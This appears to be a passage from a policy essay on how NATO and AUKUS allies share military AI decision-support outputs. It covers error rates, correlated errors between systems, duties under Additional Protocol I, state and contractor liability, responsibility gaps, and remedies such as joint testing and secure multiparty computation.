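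Talks failed in late February. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might endanger national security systems. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. On 26 March, a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the president's order and one of the designations, finding that Anthropic was likely to show that the government had unlawfully punished it for its public criticism. On 8 April, a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. Neither ruling decided whether a supplier may impose such limits.

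Both sides had a point about reliance. A military that plans around a model needs to know which uses the contract forbids before an operation begins. But a supplier often knows more than the customer about where its model fails, and a limit on use can be the most direct way to pass that knowledge on. A limit can reflect the model's performance, the company's values or, as in Anthropic's case, both. Sharing the test results behind the limit would make it more useful, because the customer could then judge which of these it reflects.

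This problem would be harder for NATO, because a model inside Maven might come with terms that fit one member's law but conflict with another's, and a government could ban the model's maker for reasons unrelated to the alliance. Vandier's case for replaceable suppliers therefore applies to the models inside Maven as much as to Palantir.

### NATO's principles and what would enforce them

In 2021, NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Reynolds and Atalan argued in CSIS's *Calibrating NATO’s Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support* (2024) that each principle needs detailed guidance and that NATO has no mechanism for enforcing AI standards on its members. The Data and AI Review Board, which oversees responsible use across the alliance, began work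 in 2023 on a certification standard that would give officials more definite criteria to check than the principles do.

The public record of Maven's approval doesn't mention such a certificate. NATO's announcement cites the command's requirements and the security accreditation. Accreditation supports part of the reliability principle, because a reliable military system has to resist intrusion. But NATO's strategy also calls for testing within defined uses throughout a system's life, so Maven would need a separate test result for each use, such as summarising reports or proposing targets.

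Governability includes being able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. NATO therefore needs its own way to switch Maven off and staff who have practised working without it. The rehearsal that would test Palantir's assurance would also test whether NATO has both.

Three months before NATO declared Maven ready, Luzeaux told the French inquiry that the use of AI for targeting in Iran raised questions about training data, possible biases and how large a role AI should have in decisions to attack. He said the legal framework still had to be defined. To put the principles into practice, a certificate would have to state which tasks NATO had tested, on which version and with what error rate, and it would have to expire when an update changed any of these.

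## Sharing AI outputs between allies, and who answers for the result

In a coalition operation, a crew may have to act on the output of a system that only an ally can run or inspect. A certificate of Maven's error rates would help the NATO headquarters that use it, but a French or German crew working with them might receive only a position and a label. If the label is wrong and the crew opens fire, responsibility could lie with the crew, commanders in either country, the states or the company that made the software.

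### Lin-Greenberg's warning

Lin-Greenberg argued in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that AI would make it harder for allies to fight and make decisions together. Allies had little experience of sharing military AI at the time, so he based his argument on theories of alliance politics and on past wars.

Lin-Greenberg's argument about fighting begins with unequal access to military AI. Some states can afford it, while others lack the money or face voters who oppose it. If AI becomes necessary for fighting, the states that have it will carry more of the burden and may resent the others. He compares this to NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999, when a few allies did most of the work because many members had few precision-guided weapons and little training with them.

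Allies could narrow the gap by sharing data, but AI needs much more data than they usually share. Intelligence services often give allies only finished reports, which leave out technical details about the source. A model needs raw images and signals, which can expose what a state's sensors can and cannot detect. Pooling data also spreads errors. An enemy could corrupt a model that the whole alliance uses by planting false images in the files of the ally with the weakest security.

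The argument about decisions is that AI could leave allied leaders far less than the four days they once had to choose a response to an attack. Before 1978, NATO expected the Warsaw Pact to need 30 days to prepare an attack, which gave leaders a week to choose. When Soviet forces improved, the estimate fell to 14 days and leaders had only four. NATO coped partly by giving senior commanders more authority to order defensive measures.

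Like Konaev and colleagues, Lin-Greenberg worries that allies trust AI to different degrees. In a 2018 survey, 13% of respondents in Japan said they trusted it, compared with 43% in Turkey.

### What the AUKUS allies have exchanged

AUKUS, a security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, is the best public test of these predictions. The three countries held their first joint AI trial on 28 April 2023 at Upavon, an airfield in southern England, using drones to look for military vehicles. The US Department of Defense's *AUKUS Partners Demonstrate Advanced Capabilities Trial* and the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners demonstrate advanced capabilities AI trial* (2023) both report that the allies exchanged AI models and retrained them while the drones were in the air. Forces News reports that the retraining improved the models' performance on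 known targets and let them identify new ones.

The allies went further in early 2024 at Project Convergence, an American exercise. Drones from all three countries shared airspace while a joint team retrained the models and sent them to the aircraft, according to the UK government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials*. The strikes were simulated. Kimberly Sablon, a Pentagon official quoted by the Australian Department of Defence (2024), said the coalition was stronger because it no longer trained its systems solely on US operational data.

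The project closest to daily use concerns submarines. All three countries fly the P-8A patrol aircraft, which drops sonobuoys, floating sensors that listen for submarines. Even close allies guard this data because it can reveal what a country can hear, where it has placed its buoys and which vessels it is following, according to an interview the Australian Naval Institute republished in 2024. With the common algorithms, each country can process data from the others' sonobuoys.

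The three countries have adopted the algorithms at different speeds. The UK government's *Dstl AI success with AUKUS* (2023) reports that British algorithms had processed data on US patrol aircraft for the first time. In September 2024, its *AUKUS statement* (2024) announced that the partners had "demonstrated and deployed" common algorithms on the P-8A. But the algorithms did not fly on an Australian P-8A until July 2025. In a June 2026 answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Boeing P-8* (2026), a British minister said only that Britain planned to fly them on its own aircraft and was learning from its partners' use of them.

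This record supports Lin-Greenberg's view that sharing data is difficult. The allies succeeded, but they are unusual in having exchanged intelligence under formal agreements for decades. Even so, they signed a new project arrangement in 2024, and in May 2026 their ministers were still trying to shorten the list of technologies that need export licences, according to the US Department of War's *Joint Statement, AUKUS Defense Ministers' Meeting*. A coalition formed for a single war would probably find sharing harder.

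Dividing allies into states with AI and states without it fits these cases less well. Britain had only nine P-8As in 2024 to the United States' 120, yet it supplied algorithms for American aircraft. Germany and France kept Maven out of their forces because they were concerned about control, rather than because they could not afford AI. Lin-Greenberg gave little attention to allies who distrust the supplier.

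The trials provide almost no evidence about joint decisions, because the three governments never had to agree under pressure on whether to fire. In the Australian Department of Defence's *AI takes flight on Talisman Sabre* (2025), the officer responsible for the ethical use of AI on the project described the AI as "a helper, not a decider".

### What the public results leave out

The three ministries' announcements describe milestones, equipment and faster analysis. The Australian Department of Defence's *Capability achievements*, for example, states that the submarine-hunting algorithms let forces locate and identify submarines more quickly than human operators could alone. None of the announcements gives a rate of false alarms or missed submarines. A faster system could still waste a crew's time if it mistakes many whales or fishing vessels for submarines.

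The allies have presumably measured some of this. Their project arrangement covers evaluating how dependable the systems are, according to Parallel Parliament's *AUKUS* (2026), and Australian scientists tested new versions of the algorithms against each other during the 2025 exercise. Publishing the results could help a submarine captain avoid detection, which is a good reason to keep them from the public but not from an allied crew that has to act on the algorithm's output.

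### When an ally's model labels a boat hostile

Suppose state A's model monitors a strait and labels a small boat hostile. State A has no forces nearby, so it passes the label to a patrol aircraft from state B. The boat will reach a convoy in ten minutes, and the aircraft's crew must decide before then whether to attack.

| What B needs to know | What B sees | What A may be unable to disclose | What B can still ask for |
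|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the label is right | "Hostile", perhaps with a confidence score | The supplier's code and the training data | Error rates in matching conditions |
| Whether the boat is still there | A position | The type and location of the sensor | The age of the data |
| Whether the test results still apply | Often nothing | What changed in the latest update | The version, and the date A tested it |
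| Whether anyone checked | State A's name on the message | The names of other sources | Whether a person or a different kind of sensor confirmed it |
| Whether B has to act | A request or an order | A's wider plans | The right to refuse |

Error rates help only if they were measured in conditions similar to those in which the system will be used. Suppose one boat in 50 is hostile, and the model flags 90% of hostile boats, along with 5% of harmless boats by day and 20% at night. By the same calculation as for the sepsis alarm, about 27% of its daytime alerts are correct, but only 8% of its night alerts are. State A can share these figures without explaining how its sensor works. If A fears that an enemy would learn to move at night, it can give B a rougher figure, such as "fewer than one night alert in ten is correct". The crew would still know to look at the boat before firing.

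The older the data, the more boats the label could refer to. A boat travelling at 20 knots covers five nautical miles in 15 minutes, so a report that old could refer to any boat in a circle of about 79 square nautical miles. In a busy strait, the crew might find a dozen boats in that area.

The version matters more when allies retrain models during a mission, as they did at Upavon, because a model can then change within hours. State A could rerun its test cases on each retrained model and give it a new version number, and state B could tell its crews which versions to accept.

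A crew with ten minutes to decide cannot negotiate all of this. The two states need to settle error rates and the right to refuse before the operation, but A can send the age of the data and the version number with each message. If A will not share a figure, B's commanders can at least decide in advance what their crews should do without it.

The right to refuse makes the other answers useful, since a crew that has to fire gains little from learning that the label is probably wrong. But if the boat is hostile, people may die because the crew refused. So the crew needs options between firing and leaving, such as flying closer, warning the boat or following it while another ship protects the convoy.

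*Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022) describes trust in AI as usually covering the provider as well as the system. Here, state B depends on two providers: the company that built the model and the ally that operates it. B may know the ally well but know nothing about the company.

### When two systems agree for the wrong reason

Suppose B's own system also labels the boat hostile. The crew will feel more confident, but that confidence is justified only if the two systems tend not to make the same mistakes.

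If each system raises a false alarm for 10% of harmless boats and their errors are independent, both will do so for 10% of 10%, or 1%. If they are copies of one model and receive the same data, they will almost always give the same answer, so both will raise a false alarm for nearly 10%. Most pairs fall between these extremes, and a formula covers the whole range:

both wrong = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

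Here p is each system's false alarm rate and r is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 for independent systems and 1 for identical ones. The table uses the earlier assumptions that one boat in 50 is hostile and that each system flags 90% of hostile boats, plus a new assumption that the systems' missed detections overlap as much as their false alarms do.

| How the systems are related | r | Both flag a harmless boat | Boat is hostile if both flag it |
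|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 1% | 62% |
| Some shared errors | 0.5 | 5.5% | 24% |
| Identical, with the same data | 1 | 10% | 16% |

A single alert also means a 16% chance that the boat is hostile, so the second alert from an identical system adds no information. A crew who mistake it for independent confirmation will believe that the boat is probably hostile, though the chance is still only 16%. This false corroboration resembles the correlation neglect that Kong and colleagues modelled in people who consult one AI.

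Allies that share a model are more likely to corroborate each other's errors. When American and Australian P-8As run the same algorithm, their crews can work together more easily, but matching results are weaker evidence than they would be from two different algorithms. Using different sonobuoys helps if the error comes from local noise, but not if the algorithm consistently misclassifies a certain kind of fishing vessel as a submarine. Two different models trained on the same pooled data can also share errors. An alliance could therefore keep an older or separately built system running as a check, even if it is slightly less accurate.

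Allies can measure how much their systems' errors overlap by giving both systems the same 200 recordings of harmless vessels. If each system flags 20 and their errors are independent, they should have about two false alarms in common. If they have 15 in common, an alert from the second system adds little evidence to an alert from the first.

A state can also mistake its own report for confirmation after allies repeat it. State A sends its label for the boat to the coalition headquarters, which includes it in a summary. State B's intelligence staff repeat the summary in their own report, and A's analysts read that report as an independent finding, even though no second sensor has seen the boat. This is hard to notice because finished intelligence leaves out where the information came from. The Patriot crew who shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had a simpler version of the problem, since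 their second check queried the same faulty transponder.

For each assessment, allies therefore need to record the sensor, the time of the observation, the model and its version, any human check, and any earlier reports it used. If State A cannot name a sensor, it can give the sensor an arbitrary code. Two reports with the same code come from the same sensor, so State B can count them as one without learning which sensor it is. State A would have to change the codes regularly, because a code that stayed the same for months could help someone work out where the sensor is.

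### The duty to verify the target

Suppose the crew fire and the boat turns out to belong to fishermen. The most relevant treaty is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. Article 57 requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian.

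The protocol binds more than 170 states, including Britain and Australia. The United States has signed but not ratified it, so Article 57 does not bind American forces as a treaty rule. The United States does accept a duty under customary law to take feasible precautions to protect civilians. Allies may still disagree about what that duty requires, and each state's forces remain bound by that state's own obligations when they fight in a coalition.

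When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that "feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time, taking military and humanitarian considerations into account. A crew may use an ally's intelligence as part of their verification. But if they could have flown past safely and seen fishing nets on deck, they would struggle to argue that the label alone was enough. If the boat was two minutes from the convoy, the label might have been the best evidence they could get. Headquarters has less of an excuse, because it had months to ask A for the model's error rates.

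Article 57 could also apply to A's officers if they chose the boat as a target and asked B to attack it. It is less clear whether the article covers an analyst who only forwarded the label. The duty protects civilians rather than allied troops, so if the boat had carried A's own marines, military and national inquiries would usually investigate their deaths.

### Who reviews a model that only one ally owns

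Under Article 36 of the same protocol, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States reviews weapons under its own policy.

Lawyers disagree about whether a decision-support system counts as a means or method of warfare. A program that orders spare parts clearly does not, but there is a strong case for reviewing one that proposes targets. If states exclude from review all software that leaves the final decision to a person, nobody may examine the labels that person relies on.

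State A may review its model for its own forces, sensors and rules, then share the model's labels with State B. State B receives only the labels, so it can argue that it has acquired nothing that needs a review. Nobody may then have examined how the model performs when B's crews use its labels. Retraining the model during a mission raises a similar question, because lawyers reviewed an earlier version. One solution is for the review to set limits, such as which kinds of target the allies may add and how accurate the retrained model must be before they use it.

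Boutin (2022), in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, considers state responsibility a relatively underexplored perspective. Her analysis covers failures during development or acquisition as well as wrongful use, according to the Asser Institute. This matters for state B because its most important mistake may have been accepting A's outputs without asking how well A had tested them.

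### When one state helps another break the law

Under international law, a state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces. If B's crew unlawfully attack the fishing boat, B is responsible whether they used binoculars or a model. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (Pacholska, 2022) argues on this basis that military AI creates no unique difficulty for state responsibility, although some of it may create difficulties for individual responsibility.

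State A's position depends partly on Article 16 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. The Articles are not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice treated Article 16 as customary law in 2007. Under Article 16, a state that aids or assists another state's wrongful act is responsible for doing so if it knew the circumstances of the act and if the act would also have been wrongful if the assisting state had committed it.

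The requirement of knowledge is hard to meet when a model makes a mistake. If A believed the label, it did not know that B was about to attack fishermen. Even if A knew that its model often mislabelled fishing boats at night and did not tell B, it knew of a serious risk but did not know that this particular boat was harmless. The Commission's commentary also expects the assisting state to intend to help with the wrongful act. On that reading, A would probably escape responsibility under Article 16, although it might have broken its own duty to take precautions if it helped choose the target.

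Article 16 applies only if the act would be wrongful for both states, which also matters when only one of them has ratified Protocol I. If B breaks a rule that exists only in the protocol, A is not responsible under Article 16 for helping unless the same rule binds A in some other way. This matters less for the basic ban on attacking civilians, because that ban binds every state.

B may also have committed no wrongful act for A to assist. If B's crew did everything feasible and made a reasonable mistake, many lawyers would conclude that B broke no rule. Neither state would then have to accept legal responsibility for the deaths of innocent people, although either could pay compensation voluntarily.

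A rule that bases responsibility on knowledge can discourage states from finding out how often their systems fail. State A's lawyers may worry that a record of night-time errors will later show that A knew of the danger, and State B's lawyers may prefer not to ask for that record. Article 57 gives states a reason to find out, because a state that could easily have asked for error rates but didn't will find it harder to show that it did everything feasible.

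If the victims are allied troops, their government may have no claim. Under the 1951 agreement on the status of NATO forces, members waive claims against one another for service personnel injured or killed on duty.

### Whether victims can sue the supplier

The fishermen's families might also try to sue the company that built A's model. If it is American, two legal doctrines stand in their way. The first comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), in which the US Supreme Court shielded military suppliers from design-defect claims if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment matched them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers that only the supplier knew about.

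The other doctrine comes from a law that prevents people from suing the US government over combat activities. In 1988, a US warship mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for a fighter and shot it down. Families of the passengers sued the government and companies that helped build the ship's air defence system. A federal appeals court rejected their claims in 1992 and extended the doctrine to suppliers.

The US Supreme Court narrowed military contractors' protection from lawsuits on 22 April 2026 in *Hencely v. Fluor*. Winston Hencely, a former soldier, sued Fluor for his injuries in a 2016 suicide bombing at a US base in Afghanistan, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor*. The bomber worked for Fluor. Miller & Chevalier's *Supreme Court Further Exposes Military Contractors to State Tort Liability* reports that the court ruled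 six to three that federal law did not block the claims. The opinion, *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), limits the combat protection to conduct that can fairly be treated as the military's own conduct or decision.

An AI supplier's protection may therefore depend on what the military told it to do. A company still has a strong defence if it built exactly the model the Pentagon specified and disclosed the model's known failures, but a weaker one if it updated the model without the notice its contract required. *Hencely* concerned a contractor accused of departing from military instructions, not the design of a weapon, so courts still have to decide how far it applies to software that recommends targets.

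Even if a court allowed their case to proceed, the families would need evidence of how the model performed, which A could keep secret. They would also have to show that the model's error caused the deaths, and the company would argue that B's crew made the final decision. State B would have no contract with the company under which to demand the records.

### Whether AI leaves a responsibility gap

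The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a responsibility gap in 2004, and Robert Sparrow applied it to autonomous weapons in 2007. They argue that it is unfair to blame people for what they could not control or foresee. A machine that learns can act in ways that neither its makers nor its operators could predict. Since it makes no sense to punish the machine, there may be nobody who can fairly be held responsible.

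The argument is less convincing for decision-support systems, because a person still decides whether to attack. But sharing between allies can create a similar gap by dividing up knowledge. In the example, A's analysts knew the model's error rate at night, but B's crew, who could see the boat, did not. The two states had enough information between them to recognise how likely the mistake was, but no single person had all of it.

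The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish expects a different failure, in which blame falls on the wrong person. She calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human operator may have had little control over what happened but still absorb the blame, which protects the system and its designers. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

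In the boat example, that person would be whoever pressed the button in B's aircraft. A's analysts are in another country, and the model's developers are even further away. But investigators don't always blame the nearest operator. They cleared the Patriot crew in the Tornado case, although a board recommended a reprimand in the F/A-18 case. Elish's argument is best read as a warning that blame tends to fall on the nearest operator.

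Others reply that command responsibility is enough. Commanders have always used weapons they did not design and people they could not fully predict, and they answer for the decision to use them. Nobody needs a new theory to criticise a commander who sends a badly trained crew into a crowded strait, and on this view the same is true of one who relies on a model without asking how often it is wrong.

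The reply works well for this broad kind of responsibility, which can include losing a command or missing a promotion. It works less well in criminal law, where command responsibility applies only if a subordinate commits a crime. The commander is then liable if he or she knew or should have known about the crime and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it. A model cannot commit a crime, and a crew who honestly mistake a fishing boat for a hostile one have usually not committed the war crime of intentionally attacking civilians.

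Accountability depends partly on a chain of command, which allies often do not share. If ally B's crew makes a mistake based on output from ally A's model, B's commander cannot discipline A's analysts or order A's supplier to correct the model, and A's commander, who controls the analysts, may have no authority over B's crew. Each commander can answer for his or her own decisions, but neither is in charge of the whole process that produced the mistake.

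Human decisions therefore explain most of the supposed gap. Someone chose to send labels without error rates, and someone else chose to accept them. It is hard to find out who they were and give them a reason to choose differently. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”?*, warn that people who think of AI as an agent that can bear responsibility may let leaders "off the moral hook". Investigators who conclude that "the model made an error" still have to establish who knew about such errors and decided to rely on the model anyway.

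### What allies could agree in advance

The main proposals address different parts of the problem:

| Remedy | What it helps with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Joint testing | Gives each ally error rates and shows which errors the systems share | Results can become outdated with each update |
| Shared logs | Show which data, version and people produced an assessment | May expose secret sources |
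| Privacy-preserving computation | Lets allies combine data without revealing it | Cannot tell whether the data is false or overlaps |
| National caveats | Let a state rule out uses it considers unsafe or unlawful | Can slow operations and shift risks to other allies |
| Authority delegated in advance | Lets junior commanders act in time | They may use force in ways that allied governments do not want |
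| Agreed inquiries | Establish afterwards who knew what | Depend on access to secret evidence |

Joint testing should come first, because the other measures work better when allies know how often a system is wrong. State B could send State A 200 recordings of harmless boats from its own waters. It should mix in recordings of hostile boats, without revealing which are which, to measure how many the model misses and to prevent A from guessing the answers. State A would run all the recordings through the model and return only the labels. If the model flagged 20 of the harmless boats, its false alarm rate in those conditions would probably be between about 7% and 15%. B would learn this without A having to disclose the model, its code or its training data.

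Allies can also test each other's systems by attacking them, as AUKUS has done. The UK government's *AUKUS trial advances AI and autonomy collaboration* describes a trial in Australia in which American and British robotic vehicles carried out missions while Australia attacked them with electronic warfare, lasers and interference with satellite navigation. An ally may find weaknesses that the developers missed, because it brings different equipment and has less reason to protect the design.

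Lin-Greenberg suggests secure multiparty computation for allies who will not share raw data. In a simple version, three states want to add up their evidence that a boat is hostile without revealing their individual scores, which are 4, 1 and −2. Each splits its score into three random-looking parts that add up to it, keeps one part and sends one to each of the others:

| | Part for A | Part for B | Part for C | Secret score |
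|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 7 | −5 | 2 | 4 |
| State B | −3 | 6 | −2 | 1 |
| State C | 1 | 4 | −7 | −2 |
| Published sum | 5 | 5 | −7 | 3 |

Each state publishes only the sum of the parts it holds. The three sums add up to 3, the correct total, but no state has seen another's score. Real systems use much larger random numbers and can run a whole model this way.

The method protects secrets but does not prevent false corroboration. If A and B obtained their scores from the same model and the same images, the total counts that evidence twice, and secrecy makes the duplication harder to spot. Each score therefore needs a code identifying its source, so that the allies can check for duplicates. The method also adds false data to the total without detecting it.

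Logs can stay secret too. When State A sends B a label, it can keep the full log entry and send only a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short code that anyone with the entry can calculate and that would change if a single character were altered. If something goes wrong, B can check whether the entry A gives investigators matches the fingerprint. This prevents A from changing the entry unnoticed, but it can't force A to hand the entry over or show that it was accurate in the first place.

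A national caveat is a restriction that a government places on what its forces may do in a coalition. State B could forbid its crews to attack on the basis of an AI label unless a person or an independent sensor has confirmed it. That protects B's crews from blame for a system they cannot inspect. But if every cautious ally adopts such a rule, the remaining states will have to carry out more of the attacks, the kind of unequal burden Lin-Greenberg expected. A caveat that lists the evidence B needs is easier for allies to work with than a ban on AI, because A can provide that evidence.

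Allies can deal with the shortage of time by delegating authority in advance. NATO considered this for missile defence, where commanders would have no time to consult governments before intercepting a missile. For AI labels, allies would need to delegate the authority to refuse as clearly as the authority to fire. Otherwise a junior officer who doubts a label will have to find a superior while time runs out.

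Allies also need to agree in advance how they will investigate mistakes. In March 2003, American aircraft killed the British soldier Matty Hull in Iraq. The United States refused to let the British coroner use the cockpit recording at the inquest until 2007, when it agreed after a newspaper had published the recording. With an AI system, investigators would need the version of the model involved, its test results, the original sensor data and the messages between the allies. A later update or routine deletion could destroy some of this evidence within days. An agreement could require each ally to preserve the evidence immediately after an incident and to give investigators from both countries access, with security clearances where necessary. It could also require the supplier to keep a working copy of that version so that investigators can rerun the data through it.
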